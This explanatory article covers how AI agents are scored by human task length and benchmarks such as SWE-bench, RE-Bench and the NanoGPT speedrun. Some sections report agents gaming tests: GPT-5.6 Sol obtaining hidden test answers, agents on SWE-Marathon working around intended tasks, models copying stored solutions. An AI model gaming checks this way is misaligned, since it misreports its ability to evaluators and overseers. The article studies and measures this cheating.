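# Measuring and extrapolating AI performance on software and research tasks

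## What is measured when an AI system is scored by the length of task it can complete?

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in units of human working time. An evaluator gives the system a collection of programming and research tasks, records which it completes, and times skilled people on the same tasks. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds on about half of the tasks. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes roughly half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, most of those that take five minutes, and few of those that take a week.

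METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, describes METR as an organisation of about 30 people. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. By April 2026, both investors and researchers were following METR's chart of time horizons, and they often trusted its individual points more than METR's own staff did.

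### Models, agents and benchmarks

Each result comes from a system built around a model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and code that takes in text and produces more text. A model alone can suggest a fix for a bug, but it cannot open the file or run the program to check whether the fix works. Engineers therefore wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps track of what has happened so far. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The agent works in steps (edit a file, run a test, read the error message) until it submits a result or uses up its budget. Some researchers, including Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of how agents fail, call the scaffold a "harness".

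A score belongs to the agent, meaning the model and its scaffold together, and not to the model alone. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent on the separate tasks that count. The oldest models have to be tested differently. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could only continue a text. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained that one way to test such a model is to give it a multiple-choice question and check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

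A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its tasks from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. Evaluators usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that pass. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat the attempts; METR's original study ran each agent about eight times on each task. A human baseline is a timed attempt at the same task by a skilled person.

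### Why percentages are hard to compare over time

Models usually do badly on a new benchmark. As developers improve them, scores climb until the best systems solve nearly everything apart from a few faulty tasks. The benchmark is then saturated and no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Rein helped write GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level, and by September 2025 he considered it mostly saturated or close to it.

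A harder benchmark then replaces the old one, and scores start again near the bottom. The percentages on the two benchmarks have no common scale. If models went from 20% to 80% on the old benchmark and then from 5% to 40% on the new one, nobody can tell from those numbers which advance was larger. Before 2025, Rein said, people who wanted to describe several years of progress had to compare the difficulty of successive benchmarks using their own judgment, and they disagreed according to what they already believed.

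The way benchmark authors choose tasks makes this worse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, points out that some well-known benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, consist of problems that the best models of the day had failed. Selecting problems this way lowers models' first scores, so the models look weaker relative to people than they are.

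High scores on exam-style benchmarks can mislead, because these benchmarks rank questions by how few people can solve them. By 2025 models could answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can answer, but they had trouble with errands such as booking a flight, which would be trivial by that ranking.

### Human time as the unit

Kwa and colleagues proposed scoring an AI system by a duration instead of a percentage. The score is how long a human needs for the tasks that the system completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the idea of describing AI systems by human working time. Ngo had written of a "one-month AGI", meaning a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who get a month for the task. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar concepts.

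The 170 tasks take people from about one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". In a 56-minute task, the agent must infer from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks starts with a working tool that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent must make it thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking any of its functions.

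The case for using human time as the unit is mainly empirical. Across the collection, the longer a task took people, the less often models completed it, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a summary for general readers, reports that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. METR attributed this to agents having more difficulty stringing many actions together than performing any single one.

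Task length also puts very different systems on the same scale. GPT-2, at two seconds, can be compared with OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025, at 110 minutes, although no ordinary benchmark could usefully test both. With enough such points, one can estimate how fast the horizon grows; it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Readers can also picture an hour of work much more easily than a score of 62% on a named benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same unit. It sorts the company's internal research tasks by the hours of human work they would need and gives a success rate for each band, though those hours are estimated rather than timed.

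Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, questioned whether the time a task takes is the same as its difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein replied that METR deliberately leaves expertise out because many benchmarks already measure how rare a skill is, and METR wanted something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He called this speculative and admitted that the suite does not exclude expertise entirely, since one of its long cybersecurity tasks, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on knowing the literature than on a long series of steps.

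Over the full range of task lengths, the time a task takes humans predicts AI failure well. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a May 2025 critique by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, therefore goes too far when it praises the care put into the tasks but argues that grading difficulty by human time is a flawed premise that undoes the rest. The full range is very wide, however, and the relation is much looser within parts of it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Advancing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

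In at least one collection of software tasks, longer tasks don't seem to be harder for models. SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance jobs with real payments, and OpenAI found that a job's price, which should rise with the hours of work involved, did not correlate with whether a model could do it. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that he still did not know why.

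Measuring task length does not prevent saturation either. To locate a system's horizon, an evaluator needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it cannot, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were too hard. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its progress report for February described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates the effect with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

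Measuring task length lets an evaluator add longer tasks and keep the same scale, whereas a percentage score would have to start again with the new set of tasks. METR did this in November 2026 with the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended.

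### What a time horizon is not

The hours on METR's chart measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a horizon of eight hours may never have run for eight hours on any task. The term "horizon" is easy to misread, and in May 2026 Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, wrongly told readers that the chart tracks how long an AI system can stay on task before it makes errors.

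A long run can be a sign that an agent has failed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker in a simulated company where some code was located. It sent the question to the wrong person and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. A large amount of work doesn't necessarily make a task long either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system is a long task in METR's sense when each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

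The horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, though people also read it as a statement about human work in general. METR chose these fields partly because they bear on the dangers it worries about most, and partly because a program can check the answers. The same model can have a very different horizon on other kinds of tasks. The January note reports values 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. When METR's chart reached 16 hours, Marcus proposed a more everyday test in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which was to watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly.

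Even within software, the length of a task depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners are skilled professionals, but they are as new to each task as a freelancer or an employee in the first week would be. Someone who has worked on the code for years is much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could thus count as a task of anywhere from 50 minutes to three hours. The agents' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A company should therefore expect an agent to take over much less of its senior engineers' day than the headline number of hours suggests.

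The 50% figure describes average success across tasks of a given length, not the odds on each task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may also be too unreliable to use on tasks shorter than its horizon. In the original study, the horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, and the January note says that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar is therefore a fair warning to anyone planning to rely on an agent. It applies less to METR's main intended use of the measure, tracking how quickly the horizon changes, because the 80% horizon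 had been doubling at nearly the same pace.

A forecast that AI agents will complete month-long projects by a given year depends on seven steps, and an error in any of them affects the forecast. First, someone writes a task and builds the computer environment in which an agent will attempt it. Second, a program, or sometimes a person, scores the agent's work. Third, skilled people are timed doing the same task, or an expert estimates how long they would need. Fourth, researchers fit a curve to the agent's passes and failures to calculate its time horizon. Fifth, they plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates to find a trend. Sixth, forecasters extend that trend, with or without allowing for a change of pace. Seventh, they apply the results from test tasks to the work that people are paid to do, in software and other fields.

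## How is a programming task turned into an automatic test?

Each task in METR's suite consists of instructions, starting files and a scoring program. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the starting files usually contain code, data or documentation. In one nine-minute task, an agent receives the input files for a simulation of moving molecules and has to find and fix a bug in them. The agent works at a command line, and the people METR times on the task generally get the same instructions and tools.

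When the agent submits its work, the scoring program scores it from 0 to 1. On many tasks, only 0 and 1 are possible. On the others, as Kwa and colleagues explain, METR sets a threshold for success, the same one that human baseliners try to reach. METR also limits how long an agent may work and how many tokens it may use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. By 2026, METR was running each agent six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs per evaluation.

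A program can grade that many runs cheaply, but only if the answers are in a form it can check. It is easy to check that a function returns the right numbers but, as David Rein pointed out on AXRP, hard to check that a short story is good. Even within software, automatic scoring favours tasks that have a fixed form of answer and need little judgment.

### Tests made from finished work

Software projects already contain thousands of small jobs with tests attached, so an evaluator can collect these instead of inventing new ones. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took such jobs from GitHub, a website where many programmers keep and discuss their code. An "issue" describes a bug or asks for a feature. A "pull request" proposes a change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Many pull requests contain both a fix and new tests to show that the fix works.

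To turn an issue and its fix into a task, Jimenez and colleagues restored the code to its state before the fix. The model gets this old code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the tests, and has to write its own change. The scoring program applies the change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, while the second passed both times. The model has to pass every test in both groups, so it must repair the fault without breaking anything that used to work.

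Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the cases where the software installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The average project had about 3,000 files and the average fix changed 33 lines in one or two of them, so a large part of the work was finding where to make the change. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

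Some of these tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a correct fix. OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. AI companies soon began reporting their scores on it with almost every major release.

### What the audits of 2026 found

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tests were limiting scores. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

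In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one problem in pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. That name appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library sympy had fixed three bugs. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

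The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models were already within three points of that.

Some models passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests for the web framework Django require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes for a later version of Django. Researchers call this contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test material or something close to it.

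In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination and found that most models did about as well on issues resolved after the start of that year as on older ones, which they took as an encouraging sign. In 2026, OpenAI checked more directly by having GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified problem for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini needed only a task's identification code. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given them away. The audit doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised, so nobody can correct the published scores for memorisation. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

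In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent both problems. They took public code only from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code, because they expected AI companies to be reluctant to train on it. They also bought private code from startups. To make the tasks harder, they left out every fix of fewer than ten lines. The average fix in Pro changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 fixes in Verified change only one or two lines. To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of the job, since an engineer often has to work out what the issue's writer wants.

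SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks. Deng and colleagues published 731 of them, kept 858 in reserve, and reported results on the 276 from startups without releasing the code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code, but familiarity with the public projects could also explain it, and these figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

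OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI doesn't say which model or settings produced the 23.3%, and the best result in Deng and colleagues' own table, for models available in September 2025, is 43.6%. OpenAI also reports a second audit, from later in 2026, in which an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's researchers, with AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

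Overly strict tests and missing requirements can lower scores by making good agents fail, while tests that check too little can raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, more than twice as often as the researchers and their agents did. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes presumably come from weak tests, and others from good guesses or memory. In a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had separately audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken".

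OpenAI attributes the problem to how the tasks were created. People wrote the issues and pull requests for colleagues who could ask questions, and they wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct solution. Two rounds of expert review, for Verified and then for Pro, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch.

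### Tasks written for the purpose

METR had taken that route with HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in its original suite, TH1. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Some require the agent to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and others to find a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. METR wanted realistic work that someone with a few years of experience in the field could do, rather than the hardest possible tasks. The tasks come in 46 families of close variants, such as making a three-by-three crossword and then a five-by-five one. A model that can do one member of a family can often do the others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

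HCAST's shortest tasks take people about a minute, which is too long for a model like GPT-2 to complete. METR therefore wrote 66 software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Three of the five SWAA families are multiple-choice decisions about which file to open, which team at a company should investigate an alert, and what to do with a request. In the other two, the model fills in a missing word of code or does a bit of arithmetic. The seven remaining tasks in TH1 are the research problems of RE-Bench, which work differently because they have no natural pass mark.

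A person completed each of METR's tasks at least once, which showed that the instructions were sufficient. METR wrote 71 SWAA tasks before running any models on them, so that it could not favour tasks that models did well or badly on, and discarded the five that more than one human had failed. To limit contamination, METR keeps most of the HCAST tasks private, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro.

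Some faulty tasks still got into METR's original suite. When METR released an enlarged suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, rewrote 40 and changed only the estimated human time for another 13. It usually removed or rewrote a task because the description was confusing, agents could easily cheat or the scoring program contained errors. These 55 tasks made up almost a third of the original suite, which is close to the share of SWE-bench Pro that OpenAI judged broken. Some of them may still have given usable results, though, such as a task with only one confusing sentence in its instructions.

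TH1.1 also gained 73 HCAST tasks that had not passed METR's checks in time for the original study. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to chance. The choice and condition of the tasks can therefore change a single model's result by half or more, even when the tasks are written carefully.

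### Cheating

An agent can pass a test without doing the work. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. This differs from contamination, in which a model remembers an answer from its training, but the two can be similar in practice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking organisation Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied existing solutions from the projects' stored histories. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, reports changing the official test environment to prevent this. Two published SWE-bench Pro scores may therefore come from tests that differ in how easily an agent could find the answer.

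Long tasks give agents more opportunities to get around the intended work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 software tasks so long that an average attempt used 27.2 million tokens. People attacked the tests in advance to find weaknesses, and the benchmark included several layers of protection, but agents still tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of runs.

A scoring program cannot catch cheating that its author didn't foresee, because the result looks like a pass. METR therefore examines the records of what agents did. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. This takes judgment, because reviewers may disagree about whether a shortcut is clever or counts as cheating.

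METR's standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. For most models the choice of rule had made little difference, but METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its usual scaffold. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of its 50% time horizon from the same set of runs:

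| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, and it succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats all six times, the first rate is 0%, the second can't be calculated and the third is 100%. Sol cheated on every attempt at several of the long tasks that would have been most useful to METR for measuring its limits, which is why the interval for the middle estimate is so wide.

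Each rule can distort the result. An agent that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for gaming the test. Discarding it would inflate the result if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement of the horizon.

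METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark results, so the time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI, which developed Sol, supplied those benchmark results and had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

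### Scaffold and budget

METR suspects that an agent's rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the task. The same may be true of its honest successes. METR could test this in January 2026, when it moved from Vivaria, a system for running agents that it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the original tasks in both and got these 50% time horizons, in minutes:

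| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when compared task by task, and METR concluded that Vivaria's scaffold suited those two models somewhat better. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks larger but was not statistically significant. All of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the time horizons; the interval for Opus 4.5 in Inspect runs from 106 to 1,258 minutes. When METR repeated the comparison on the enlarged suite with three of the models, the differences almost disappeared. The time horizon for o3 was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The move to Inspect therefore explains little of the difference between METR's old and new estimates.

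Larger differences between scaffolds can affect scores more. Deng and colleagues reported their main results on SWE-bench Pro with a scaffold called SWE-Agent. They also tried Agentless, but it had trouble with changes to several files, which most of their tasks require. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on the original SWE-bench with hardly any scaffold. A search program chose some files for the model to read, and the model wrote its fix without being able to open other files or run the code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had changed, its score rose to 4.8%. Better models alone therefore do not explain much of the later rise in SWE-bench scores, since the later systems could search the code and test their own changes.

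A tight budget can also hide an agent's ability. Deng and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 turns, regardless of the task's size. An agent that needs 60 turns to finish therefore gets the same score as one that could never solve the task. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. However, giving a model more text to read does not always help. Claude 2 solved fewer SWE-bench problems as Jimenez and colleagues showed it more of the code, falling from 1.96% at the smallest of three settings to 1.22% at the largest, because it had trouble finding the relevant lines.

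## How are research tasks scored when there is no simple pass mark?

Research results are mostly matters of degree, unlike a bug fix, which either passes its tests or fails them. A new way of training a language model may be 1% faster than the old one, or 10%, or faster only for small models. An evaluator must either decide how much improvement counts as success or report the improvement itself.

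Research also takes a lot of time and money to check. A unit test takes seconds, but an AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, then train it again because results vary by chance. METR (2026) notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows how a new training method performs on its largest models. An agent's result therefore depends on its budget for experiments as well as its ability.

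Research also involves choosing what to work on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent cannot do this by raising a score step by step. It has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when to start over. If a benchmark gives the agent a number to improve, its designers have already chosen what the agent will work on.

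### Agents and experts on the same problems

METR built *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) to compare agents with human experts on research engineering. It consists of seven machine-learning problems, which METR calls environments. One is to write a faster program for a graphics processor, and another is to build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations. A third is to predict the best settings for a large training run using only small experiments. Each environment provides a working starting solution that leaves a lot of room for improvement.

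The raw results come in different units, such as seconds or prediction error, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and anything better scores above 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, scoring above 0 in 82% of them and matching or beating the reference in 24%.

Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Wijk and colleagues divided long budgets into separate attempts and kept the best result, so the 32-hour human score was the best of four eight-hour attempts.

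The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most when time was short. The experts presumably spent much of the first two hours learning the problem, but gained more from the hours that followed. In July 2026 METR still thought agents typically did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. But the benchmarks it cited were from 2024 and 2025, and the agents tested on them were much weaker than those of 2026.

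### Turning a score into a pass or a failure

Calculating a time horizon requires scoring attempts as passes or failures, so Kwa and colleagues had to set pass marks for the RE-Bench problems. An evaluator can choose a mark and use the average time people take to reach it as the length of the task.

Suppose experts average 0.3 on a problem after two hours and 0.6 after eight. With a pass mark of 0.3, the problem is a two-hour task, and with a pass mark of 0.6, it is an eight-hour task. An agent that scores 0.5 passes at the lower mark and fails at the higher one. At the higher mark, an agent that scores 0.59 gets the same result as one that made no progress.

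This loss of information is one of two weaknesses METR sees in using time horizons for research. An evaluator using the full scores would need fewer runs to tell two models apart. The other weakness is that a time horizon does not fully specify how much an agent may spend on tokens and experiments. This hardly matters if the agent stops improving long before its costs reach those of a person doing the same task. If it is still improving at that point, the result depends on when the evaluator stops it.

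### Competitions and replications

OpenAI has published two research benchmarks that set their standards differently. One, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and a program compares their accuracy with the original contestants' results. The pass mark is usually a bronze medal, which requires finishing in the top 10% to 40%, depending on the number of teams. When OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024, its o1-preview model won at least bronze in 16.9% of the competitions.

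*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without their original code. OpenAI worked with each paper's authors to develop a rubric for it. The rubrics divide the work into 8,316 small requirements in total, such as implementing a certain step or obtaining a certain result. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average of these marks, so an agent can earn partial credit for an unfinished replication.

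When PaperBench was released in April 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 outscored them in the early hours, as agents had also done against people on RE-Bench. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so these scores are a poor guide to the agents of 2026.

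Neither benchmark tests the ability to choose a research question. A Kaggle competitor knows which number to improve, and someone replicating a paper knows what the experiments should show. MLE-bench is also open to contamination, because people have discussed many of the old competitions online.

### What a dollar of research buys

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that keeps the continuous score and counts all the costs. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. With a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more than people, and with a larger one it would achieve less.

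A simpler measure would be the cost of reaching a fixed score, which METR (2026) discussed in another note that month. But a model that never reaches the score has no finite cost, and newer models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much was spent.

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about as many as the smallest GPT-2. The hardware (eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors) and the required accuracy are fixed, but contestants can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

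METR first had to estimate what people's improvements cost. Two of the most active contributors said that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, had taken about 142 hours, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records METR could check against the contributors' answers. After correcting for this, METR arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

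METR then tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, which was set in March 2026 and had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000 of spending on the model and its experiments.

The agents' own results overstated their progress, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by luck. METR therefore ran every apparent improvement at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0, while the other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5's final code was about 1% faster than record 78 and Opus 4.8's was about 1.5% faster, roughly the improvement that one or two human contributions achieve.

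Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. After spending that much, it had made the code about 1.3% faster, the same gain that $3,300 of human work would buy at METR's rate. Further spending added little, and a second run would not simply double the gain. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who quickly collects the apples within reach but can't get the rest however long they work. METR estimates that people have spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun in total, worth $250,000, and concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on its progress.

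The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. METR recalculated them for two other rates:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people can make the code 1% faster for $1,000, the agents are worth using only for about the first $100, and GPT-5.5 does better than Opus 4.8. If the same speedup costs people $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 exceeds the largest budget METR allowed.

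METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost. Its estimate leaves out background thinking and discussion, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported for direct work. Counting this time would make the agents look better. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records.

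The agents, by contrast, spent about 70–90% of most budgets on experiments, because METR gave them 32 graphics processors to use continuously. METR expects that a cheaper set-up would hardly change the horizons. This is right at a human cost of $2,500 per 1%, since Opus 4.8 had already made most of its gain when it reached $3,300. Even with free experiments and tokens, its horizon would have been only about $3,600. At $1,000 per 1%, however, the same calculation raises its horizon from $120 to about $1,440, so METR's expectation holds only if its estimate of human costs is roughly right.

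METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had done, and he would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. The ideas he would have accepted accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took. He rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the contest's exact accuracy target, such as freezing part of the model when it had almost reached that target. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", which he considered acceptable but less useful for other models.

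The choice of starting point also affects the result. METR first started some runs from a November 2024 record, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would use "known speedrun improvements" and copied later records from memory. Starting from record 78 avoided this, since none of the models showed any knowledge of later records. By then, however, other AI agents had already contributed to the code, which left fewer easy gains for the agents being tested.

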